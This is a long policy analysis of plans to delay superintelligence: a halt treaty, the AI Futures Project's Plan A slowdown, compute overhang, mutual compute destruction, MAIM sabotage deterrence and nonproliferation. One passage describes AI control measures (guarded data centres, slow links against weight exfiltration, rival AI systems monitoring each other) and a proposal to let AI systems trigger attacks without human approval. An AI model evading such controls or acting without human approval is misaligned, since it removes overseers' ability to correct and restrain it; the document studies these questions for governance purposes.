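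The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date, only a review every three years. They say that postponing superintelligence until it is safe could take decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Even if alignment were solved quickly, governments would want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. The conditions they suggest for lifting the halt include a field of alignment research with years of success in solving problems, and expert consensus that its methods would work on superintelligent systems.

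A critic who discussed the draft online agreed that the world might need a halt lasting decades, but objected that the draft blurs this with the claim that it does need one. The distinction affects the odds of success, because a treaty that collapses after twelve years will still have lasted long enough if alignment takes eight. But when the treaty begins, nobody will know how long alignment will take, so governments that want to be confident of success need a chokepoint that could hold for decades, even if they end up needing it for only eight years.

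The same critic objected that a halt would leave alignment researchers with weak AI systems and little compute for experiments, so the halt might have to last longer. But the draft lets the technical body exempt some work from the limits, including safety evaluations, and another participant in the discussion expected governments to grant such exceptions readily. Scher and colleagues disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about how far to trust AI systems to do alignment research. They doubt that early systems could solve alignment quickly, and they think systems capable enough to do so might be too dangerous to rely on.

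### Why a long halt has to stop research too

A limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. The banned size of training run is 100 times larger than the size anyone may do freely. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, algorithms would close that gap in

ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years.

A little over four years into the halt, anyone with 16 H100s would need a week to train a model as capable as those the treaty banned at the start. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but it would then have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Some improvements also come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

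For this reason the draft also bans research into more efficient training of general AI systems and into better AI chips. How long the halt can last depends largely on how well that ban works. If the ban held algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, closing the hundredfold gap would take 11 years instead of four. At 1.2-fold a year it would take 25. For a halt to last several decades under fixed thresholds, algorithmic progress must stay below about 20 percent a year, unless the dangerous level is far above 10²⁴ operations. At the present pace of algorithmic progress, each tenfold increase in the dangerous level adds only about two years.

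It is unclear whether governments could enforce such a ban. Scher and colleagues think they could, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Critics of AI 2040 on the forum LessWrong worry that researchers will find a far more efficient method by experimenting with small models, which need very little compute. If they are right, a chokepoint cannot provide decades of delay, even if it holds.

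### Countries that stay out or leave

MIRI accepts that a single reckless project in a country outside the treaty could undo the caution of every member. But if the United States, China and their close allies join, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI chips. Members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and the chips that outsiders already own would break down or become obsolete. Outsiders could still improve their algorithms to need less compute, but MIRI expects this to take a country with few chips many years.

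Members would also give other countries reasons to join. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, while outsiders would face sanctions and bans on imports of their AI services. The treaty has to cover Taiwan because of TSMC, but Taiwan's status is disputed, so it needs a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

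A country might instead join, build up a chip industry with the coalition's help, and then leave. The draft therefore normally lets members sell each other AI chips, but requires the consent of both the United States and China for sales of chipmaking equipment, which would stay useful long after its owner had left. The council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no member can stockpile enough for a quick dash.

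A member leaving the treaty must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After that, other countries may still sabotage or attack its AI projects if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These terms could deter a small country from leaving. If the United States or China left, only the other would be strong enough to enforce them, so the treaty lasts between them as long as both prefer it to a race.

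The draft also depends on starting early, because each year of delay makes the agreement harder to enforce. It mainly monitors training, since Scher and colleagues judged that the AI systems of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. Once systems are that capable, inspectors will also have to check how people use existing models, which is much harder.

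### Plan A: a slowdown that ends around 2040

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project believes people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but cannot prevent it permanently. In the scenario, the treaty delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | A series of alarming AI systems convinces the US government that it has lost control of events. It proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. |
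| Around 2030 | The two countries take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to audited data centres. Training stops while they work out the detailed rules. |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models again, below a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time. |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems work on alignment and other problems. |
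| Around 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI systems they have come to trust, and work on superintelligence begins. |

The United States and China each assume that the other will cheat if it can, so each has to be able to see what runs in the other's data centres. The equipment for this doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it will take one to two years to develop, so preparation has to start before the political crisis that makes a treaty possible.

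The plan also requires companies to publish their algorithms, so that no country or company gains by racing to find a better one. Governments steer progress towards larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a covert project that breaches the agreement can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre.

In the mid-2030s the plan relies on control, which means preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they want to, so it does not yet need fully aligned AI. The systems run in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a system's weights out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do. Alexander expects this to work for systems as clever as the best humans but not for superintelligent ones. He also describes working with these systems for about ten years, but the scenario's dates leave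 only about five, from the mid-2030s to 2040.

The treaty can end once governments have AI systems that they trust completely. Governments then give these systems the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, while elected politicians and other leaders continue to decide policy. Alexander thinks the world could then wait much longer for superintelligence, until 2100 if necessary, because the treaty's collapse would no longer start a race between governments that distrust each other. The 2040 date therefore depends on solving alignment for human-level systems in about five years. If that takes ten, the treaty has to last until 2045.

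### Why not fifty years?

A longer slowdown would leave more room for mistakes, but three problems get worse with time. First, treaties collapse. Scott Alexander's examples in Astral Codex Ten lasted from about two years (the Iran nuclear deal) to a few decades (the START arms-control treaties). Second, covert projects make progress. Third, as chips and algorithms improve, a university laboratory can eventually do work that once took a data centre the size of a city, and inspectors can then no longer rule out cheating. Alexander adds that other dangers AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also accumulate over time. He thinks this allows a somewhat longer delay than the first three problems do, but still decades at most.

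The time a covert project needs depends on how much compute it has. According to Alexander, inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent hidden. The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the treaty could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander's figure is just above that range, so it is a cautious one if it refers to all the world's chips.

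He also applies the percentage to China's chips alone, which gives a far smaller amount. China holds about 8 percent of the world's compute when the treaty starts, so 1.5 percent of its chips would be only 0.12 percent of the world's, near the bottom of the supplement's range. The top of the range would be more than a sixth of China's compute. An inspector who reads the figure as a share of China's chips when it is a share of the world's could underestimate the hidden stock tenfold.

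One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. A reader concluded that the project would reach superintelligence only around 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for work that the open race would have finished in about one. A member of the group replied that compute drives progress. In the open race, about half of the world's 200 million would have gone to AI research, 200 times what the covert project has.

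A rough check suggests that "more than a decade" is plausible, but it depends on how much useful knowledge reaches the covert project. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast implies that a project with a two-hundredth of the compute would be about 15 times slower. The AI Futures Project's own estimate, which Tom Davidson cites in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that ten times the compute makes progress about five times as fast once AI systems do the research. That implies the covert project would be about 40 times slower. Work that takes one year with the full compute would therefore take the covert project 15 to 40 years without outside help, and published algorithms would shorten that.

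The required length also depends on when the treaty starts. If the open race is already far into the period when AI systems improve AI, a covert project begins with better models and has less left to do. The group considers it acceptable to start one year before programming is automated, and better to start earlier. Denying a country chips before the treaty also helps, because the country then has fewer to hide. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

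### Whether a full halt would last longer

The AI Futures Project discusses a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, as an alternative. It thinks that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse "within a decade or so" and lead to another dangerous race. That race might start in worse conditions than the present one, with relations between the governments ruined and a covert project further along.

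Plan A would also have to survive for about a decade, and the paper doesn't show that a slowdown is much more durable than a halt. Plan A gives its members more to lose, since they share in rapid economic growth, but it also gives them larger data centres to misuse. The better argument for it is that it would accomplish more in the same ten years, because much stronger AI systems would be working on alignment for the last five. The paper more or less accepts this, since it advises preferring a halt if one thinks the treaty will hold and that stronger AI systems would help little with safety or would be too dangerous. It also expresses respect for a version of the halt in which the world stops for several years, works out a plan and then resumes.

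Another proposal, suggested by one reader, is to destroy much of the existing stock of chips, along with the most advanced factories and lithography machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They prefer to keep the chips, because they expect inspections to work and want people to keep the benefits of current AI. A member of the AI Futures Project conceded that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but he thought it would make a covert project more dangerous, because hidden chips would matter more once most others were gone. A covert project that improved its algorithms 10- or 100-fold during the 2030s might be a few years from automating AI research by 2040, while negotiators were still arguing about how to restart.

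Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, worked on AI 2040 for months, but he prefers other plans. He replied that a treaty could restrict the supply of compute instead of improvements to algorithms. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, so they would progress more slowly. He thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

The closer dangerous AI is when a restriction begins, the more severe the restriction must be. If three years of unrestricted research remain, the treaty has to slow research fivefold to stretch them to 15 years, or tenfold to stretch them to 30. By the rule that a tenfold change in compute changes speed fivefold, researchers could keep only a tenth or about a twenty-seventh of the compute they would otherwise have. If one year remains, they could keep only about a fiftieth for a 15-year delay, or less than a hundredth for 30 years. To cut compute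 that far quickly, governments would have to switch off many existing chips as well as end the production of new ones, because chips keep running for years.

Habryka's version would put much more strain on the chokepoint than Plan A would. Under Plan A, TSMC and the memory makers sell more chips than ever, and inspectors track them. Under a cap, these companies, the chip designers and the equipment makers would lose most of their AI business for 15 years or longer. A member of the AI Futures Project agreed that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. But compute limits would be much more expensive for the companies and countries that have to enforce them.

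### The compute that builds up during a slowdown

Davidson objects in the Forethought essay that Plan A builds up the computing power that could drive the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research and build better successors, which speeds up their own improvement. Plan A delays this by holding back software while the world builds far more data centres. This leaves a compute overhang, a stock of computing power much larger than the permitted AI systems use for research. If the treaty collapses, a government or company can turn all of that stock to research at once.

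The AI Futures Project expects the world's compute to grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, then compute *C* times as large as in 2030 makes it

5^log₁₀(*C*)

times as fast. The table below assumes that the explosion would have taken one year in 2030. The last column replaces the project's estimate with Parrack's, by which tenfold more compute gives only about 3.3 times the speed.

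| Year the treaty collapses | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed relative to 2030 | Length of the explosion | Length by Parrack's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | about 600 | less than a day | about 3 days |

No one has observed an intelligence explosion, and the bottom row extends the rule to a range where it may not hold, for instance because AI developers would still have to wait for training runs to finish. But Parrack's lower figure hardly changes the practical conclusion. A government that would have had a year to watch and react in 2030 would have a few weeks in 2033 and days at most in 2040.

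Unused algorithmic improvements add to the hardware overhang. Companies publish the methods that governments forbid them to use, so a defector could adopt several years' worth of forbidden improvements at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute to try this also rises through the 2030s. These changes make the treaty less stable, because each government has to fear that another will secretly start first, which gives it a reason to start first itself.

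How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous the alternative is. If an unregulated race would almost certainly end in catastrophe, a faster explosion can add little harm. Davidson contrasts this with a world where a compute shortage would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10 percent. In that world, the plan could create a fast explosion that would not otherwise have happened. For someone who holds that view, each further year of slowdown allows more alignment research but makes its collapse more dangerous.

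### Mutual destruction of compute

The AI Futures Project proposes to address the overhang with Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada, within American reach. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If either side broke the treaty, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centres, leaving nobody with the compute for a fast intelligence explosion. The idea resembles MAIM, the proposal that states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, but here both sides agree to be vulnerable.

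Davidson doubts that it would work for three reasons. First, a country would have to detect a violation within days, and by then the explosion might be over, or the violator might have copied its new systems and methods to a safe place. Second, the country would have to quickly destroy data centres that the violator had prepared to defend. To address this, he suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from the region where its data centres are. Third, once there are three AI powers, none can be sure of stopping another by itself. If Europe's data centres were partly within American reach and partly within Chinese reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy some of them.

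Davidson's greatest worry is that governments would not carry out the attacks Plan A relies on. In nuclear deterrence, the United States refrains from attacking Russia because it expects Russia to strike back. By the same logic, China would leave American data centres alone because the United States would destroy China's in return, but Plan A needs China to attack anyway. The destruction would also have to be enormous, because a violator could rebuild its data centres unless the other side also destroyed its chip factories and the robots that build them. By the mid-2030s this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to relax export controls, and Davidson expects far greater pressure against a decision of this size.

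Retaliating would also leave China further behind. In the scenario, China has 20 percent of the world's compute by 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. Both keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they had before the treaty, and these would survive the destruction. China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth, and the American violator would still have its head start in research. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about winning would rather race than retaliate. The threat of retaliation therefore works only if both governments remain convinced, through changes of president and public mood, that a fast intelligence explosion is too dangerous for everyone.

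To remove this doubt, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval when they detect a violation. But governments would then have to trust an AI system with a decision about war while the treaty is still giving them time to learn which AI systems they can trust.

Davidson would rather allow software progress before hardware growth. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and then let software improve slowly. This would leave less compute to misuse if the treaty failed. However, software spreads to covert projects more easily than hardware does. Progress through larger training runs is probably also safer than progress through new methods, because a large model can reason in readable text, whereas efficient new designs may reason in a form that humans cannot follow. Davidson isn't sure which order is safer overall.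 He favours starting with software because governments could later allow more data centres, but would find it very hard to tear down valuable ones already built.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, similarly argues that building the data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious threat, inspections are reliable and the threat of mutual destruction is credible. These conditions leave open what to do if, for example, inspections turn out to be unreliable in 2034, when the data centres already exist.

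Even if all three conditions hold, Plan A uses up the American advantage in chips. China's share of the world's compute grows from 8 to 20 percent under the treaty, and the published algorithms bring its researchers level with the Americans. Mutual destruction would remove most of China's new compute, but its researchers would keep what they had learned. Davidson expects that by then China would probably have caught up in chip technology as well, and its industrial strength might let it win a new race. He still thinks Plan A reduces the danger from AI by more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance, and he is looking for versions that preserve the present balance. Without one, the United States can offer access to chips in exchange for a treaty only once. If the treaty collapsed in 2040, the United States could not expect a renewed ban on chip sales to hold China back as the current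 ban does.

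## How long deterrence by threatened sabotage needs chip denial

The AI Futures Project's plan for mutual destruction of compute depends on two governments agreeing to leave their data centres open to attack. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states are already in much the same position without a treaty. They named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their view, a state that seems close to superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and this expectation will discourage it from trying.

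MAIM works only as long as each side's AI projects stay visible to the other and open to sabotage, so that is the period to measure. It doesn't require a ban on chip sales to China.

### Who threatens whom

China would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, and the United States would sabotage a Chinese one, for two reasons. The rival might use a superintelligent system to dominate everyone else, perhaps even making their nuclear weapons useless. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, including its friends. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) conclude in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that even allies would be gravely concerned.

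MAIM relies on attacking first, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that it may be hard to tell who is behind an attack, which would weaken a threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state fearing sabotage has reason to hold back whether or not it could identify the saboteur.

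The three authors propose a ladder of escalation, so that the target can back down before the damage becomes severe. The table draws on critics' later assessments of how much the steps would achieve: MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the review *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* by Oscar Delaney of IAPS, and Michael Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

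| Step | Example | Likely effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watching a rival's research or stealing its models | No delay, but theft narrows the gap |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run, or paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables | Developers return to the last good copy and carry on |
| Cyberattack on hardware | Malicious code that destroys chips | Partial damage: Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked centrifuges, probably affected 11 percent of those it could have |
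| Missile strikes | Destroying data centres and power supplies | Depends on reaching hundreds of targets, which Mazarr thinks neither country can do without nuclear weapons |
| High-altitude nuclear explosion | An electromagnetic pulse that burns out electronics across a country | A delay of years, with damage far beyond AI |

The steps most likely to stop a project for long are also the most likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja still think the threat of sabotage is credible, because frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide or protect. In 2025 they described security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, so a state with good spies could learn what a rival was doing and where.

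### How long projects stay exposed

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. The time needed depends partly on how soon inspections could replace spying. Astral Codex Ten estimated that developing the inspection equipment for the Plan A treaty would take one to two years, and negotiations take time too. If governments started only once a bid for superintelligence was possible, the threat of sabotage would have to work for perhaps two or three years. They could shorten this by developing the equipment in advance. In the earlier formula, *A* is the year in which a state could first make a serious bid, and *E* is the year in which such a bid could survive sabotage.

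One way to survive sabotage is to harden data centres, for example by building them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is difficult because the largest sites give off so much heat, and they expect the cost to slow the builder's research. Construction is also visible, and a defender of the proposal, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre before its rival finished it.

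A developer could instead spread a training run over many smaller sites. MIRI points out that an attacker would then face different kinds of hardware under different operators, who could limit the damage by switching off the power. For now the largest sites are still growing, which favours the attacker. But Wildeford and Delaney expect better algorithms and distributed training to make AI less dependent on particular buildings. The defender of MAIM also conceded that states would have to work to preserve their mutual vulnerability.

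Hiding becomes easier as algorithms improve. Suppose the first system able to do AI research without human help needs 10 million H100-equivalents, a figure chosen only for illustration. A state that could hide 500,000, the size of the Chinese covert project in *AI 2040*, would have a twentieth of the required compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the hidden project would have enough after

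ln(20) / ln(3) = 2.7 years.

A hidden project of this size would be dangerous mainly if MAIM was working, because it could overtake the visible projects while they all held back for fear of sabotage. Otherwise it would be far behind them. On these numbers, governments would have less than three years to replace the threat of sabotage with inspections.

A government might also deliberately end its own vulnerability to sabotage. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain from attacking it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry and would not restrict the pace of progress. If the United States took this advice, China would gradually lose the ability to threaten American projects, even if American companies never intended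 to bid for dominance.

Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and sabotage them by milder means than missiles. The alignment strategy that relies on a lead needs strong security.

### Chips from Taiwan

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States make more advanced chips at home, because American companies depend on factories in Taiwan, which China could blockade or invade. It also recommends restricting chips to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, a separate purpose from holding back China.

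A blockade would leave American data centres running but stop their stock of chips from growing, so progress would depend on better algorithms and on chips from elsewhere. In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja thought powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Building replacement capacity takes longer than a short blockade would last. TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona took about four and a half years to go from announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024, when the company's Taiwanese factories were already using a newer process. A country that wanted to be independent would also need enough packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory. American dependence on Taiwan will therefore probably last beyond 2030, even if new projects go well.

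Domestic chip factories would make the United States more secure but might not make MAIM more stable. Blocking chip deliveries is one of China's less violent ways to slow an American AI project. If that stopped working, China would have to choose between cyberattacks, which may achieve little, and strikes on American soil. But the present dependence on foreign factories is also dangerous. Delaney expects that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun over Taiwan.

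### Whether China would act, and in time

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives his odds for each, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

| Claim | Odds | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% | Its nuclear weapons might still protect it, and its leaders may find such forecasts hard to believe |
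| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | Fear of retaliation, no clear red line, and norms against attacking civilian projects |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in protected and dispersed data centres |

Multiplying the odds gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI as its supporters predict. The same numbers give a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one researcher's guesses, and multiplying them treats the claims as more independent than they are. Delaney notes, for example, that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Still, if his odds are about right, a government that counts on sabotage to slow its rivals will probably be disappointed.

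A red line is a step that a state has said it will not tolerate. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, the launch of a weapon. But AI capability grows gradually, so a developer can keep taking small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They also think an imprecise line can be useful. No rival has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. Delaney makes a similar point about NATO, which deters Russian aircraft near its member countries without having defined exactly what would make it shoot. If talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show the rival where the line is.

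MIRI objects that the recursion comes too late. AI systems gradually take over more of the research, and a model can gain abilities after training, so even its developers may not know when they have reached the line, and a foreign government has to judge from outside. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, also challenges the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold in time. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) finds that rivals' progress is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM acknowledge.

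Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs good information about a rival before it can threaten the right project at the right time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with the espionage they already conduct and add inspections as their leverage grows. That is plausible if recursive AI self-improvement is slow enough to give them time.

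According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. But that time may shrink if MAIM holds back software while companies keep building data centres, because this creates the same compute overhang as Plan A. If the explosion then took about two weeks, as estimated earlier for 2033, a government that needed a month to confirm a report and choose a response would be too late.

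MIRI would set the line earlier, at chip factories or at the concentration of compute in large data centres, which outsiders can watch more easily. States would then deter each other from advanced AI development in general and give up some of its benefits. Chips would also become central to the strategy again, because each side would have to limit its own compute as well as its rival's.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

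A rival can rebuild what an attack destroys. MIRI's author observed tabletop exercises in which the players for the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, slowing both. The author had yet to see an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped AI development. The sample was small, and players in a game can take risks that real governments wouldn't. But if sabotage only delays a project, the threat of it may not deter a state that expects superintelligence to make it dominant.

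Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A developer that fears sabotage has to spend on protection, which slows its research, and has a reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. MAIM is therefore a way to gain time, and Delaney counts a delay of only six months as success. Six months is within the range of Greenblatt's Plan C, but far short of the years that MIRI or the AI Futures Project want. MAIM could provide those years only by leading to an agreement.

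Mazarr thinks the threat itself could cause a war. Each side would watch the other's progress, constantly afraid of acting too late, and might strike because of a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which adds warnings and chances to back down. They are right that governments may consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends. But their advice to keep projects vulnerable adds to the danger, because a nervous government has more to gain from striking first at a target it can destroy.

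Mazarr also expects a different kind of progress from the one behind MAIM. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains the power to dominate the others. If he is right, protected data centres and promises not to attack are safer. If a recursion can turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, protection would take away the last means of stopping it.

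### What chip denial does to the threat

How much reason a country has to sabotage a rival depends on how far behind it expects to fall. The same defender of MAIM accepted that if the gap between the United States and China was sure to stay small, neither would have much reason to attack. A difference in compute could make the gap much larger once a recursion began. Assume, as in the earlier illustration, that hardware grows fivefold a year on both sides. The leader's AI systems now do the research, and its algorithms improve thirtyfold a year. The rival's algorithms improve threefold a year until it reaches the point where the leader's recursion began.

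| Leader's advantage in effective compute at the start | Time until the rival can start its own recursion | Leader's advantage by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 months | about 4× |
| 4× | 6 months | 13× |
| 10× | 10 months | about 70× |

The growth rates are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. A larger starting advantage also leaves more time for the gap to widen. A rival with half the leader's compute might wait three months and catch up, but one with a tenth would have to accept a seventyfold disadvantage or try to prevent it.

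Chip denial also weakens China's alternatives to sabotage, which could give it more reason to attack. Delaney lists China's confidence that it could quickly copy American advances as a reason not to attack, but notes that a shortage of compute might leave China uncompetitive even with the same models. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries in Russia's position might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

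A country near parity in compute has more to lose from a cycle of sabotage than one with little compute, because it has valuable data centres of its own to protect. It also has more to offer by slowing down in return for American restraint, and Delaney expects the United States to back down more readily if China makes that offer.

Denial does help deterrence in some ways. It makes a Chinese bid for dominance less likely, which gives the United States less reason to attack China, and it leaves China with fewer chips to hide. Scott Alexander argues that a losing China would want a treaty, but the same fear of losing could lead it to sabotage. Its choice may depend on whether the United States offers a deal before China thinks it is too late.

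If China is denied chips, it might also notice the danger too late to deter anyone. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more doubtful than those in the United States that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If a chip shortage pushed Chinese researchers towards other designs that need fewer chips, an American breakthrough could take them by surprise. Denial might then remove the threat that is supposed to restrain the United States.

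A government relying on MAIM therefore does not need years of chip denial against China, and it might prefer that China be only slightly behind. A government using denial to gain time for alignment must also plan for sabotage. Together, Delaney's first two probabilities give a 42 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would set American development back by at least six months. Such a setback would leave at most four months of a ten-month lead.

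## How long dangerous capabilities can be kept from spreading

An AI model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help a criminal gang break into a hospital's network or guide a beginner in a terrorist group through making a dangerous pathogen. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping such capabilities from terrorists, criminals and minor states. It can succeed even if several great powers already have the capabilities, as long as they spread no further.

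*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, also contains a plan for nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips to make it harder for a group to train or run its own model. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft and add safeguards that make the models they run for customers refuse to help with attacks.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner objected that the plan treats two different targets alike. One is the frontier, meaning whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. As algorithms improve, small groups become able to reach the fixed level but not the frontier.

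### Why a fixed capability gets away

Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes whatever success nonproliferation has had to a physical bottleneck, the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. Toner asks what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with large enrichment plants but eventually suspect anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

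For AI, the calculation applied earlier to MIRI's draft treaty also gives the time before a denied group has enough compute. Suppose its compute is *g* times too small when a leading developer first reaches the dangerous capability, and better methods divide the compute needed by *a* each year. Suppose also that the chip coalition is perfect, so the group never gets another chip. It has enough when *a*ᵗ = *g*, which gives

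years of waiting = ln(*g*) / ln(*a*).

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10 times too little compute | 100 times too little | 1,000 times too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Making a group's shortage ten times worse adds only one more step across the table, which is ten months at the 16-fold rate. Perfect enforcement doesn't help much either. If leaks let the group's compute double every year, a hundredfold shortage would last 2.6 years instead of 4.2 at the 3-fold rate, and 1.3 years instead of 1.7 at the 16-fold rate, a difference of about four months.

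Toner calls chip export controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. If a leading developer uses 100,000 chips and both train for the same length of time, the basement group has 1/12,500 of the developer's compute. It catches up after 8.6 years at the 3-fold rate and after 2.3 years at the 60-fold rate. The formula probably understates the wait for such a group, because it assumes that the group learns every new method immediately and has the skill to use it. But a patient group can train for longer than a company would, which reduces its compute shortage.

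The idea that efficiency both spreads capabilities and advances the frontier goes back to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper describes an access effect, by which more people can afford a given capability each year, and a performance effect, by which everyone gets more out of the compute they already have. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has one, and methods become six times more efficient in a year. A capability that took 100 units now takes about 17, so the follower is much closer to reaching it. But the leader's 100 units can now do what 600 did before, so the leader still has 100 times the follower's effective compute.

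Because of the performance effect, the largest investors in compute also usually encounter new dangers first, so Pilz, Heim and Brown assign them a special responsibility.

### Three-fold or sixty-fold

A 100-fold compute shortage protects for more than four years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and for little more than one year if it improves 60-fold a year. The 3-fold figure comes from earlier work at Epoch AI, which covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two similar figures, Amodei's guess of 4-fold and a 3-fold estimate based on the falling price of using AI models.

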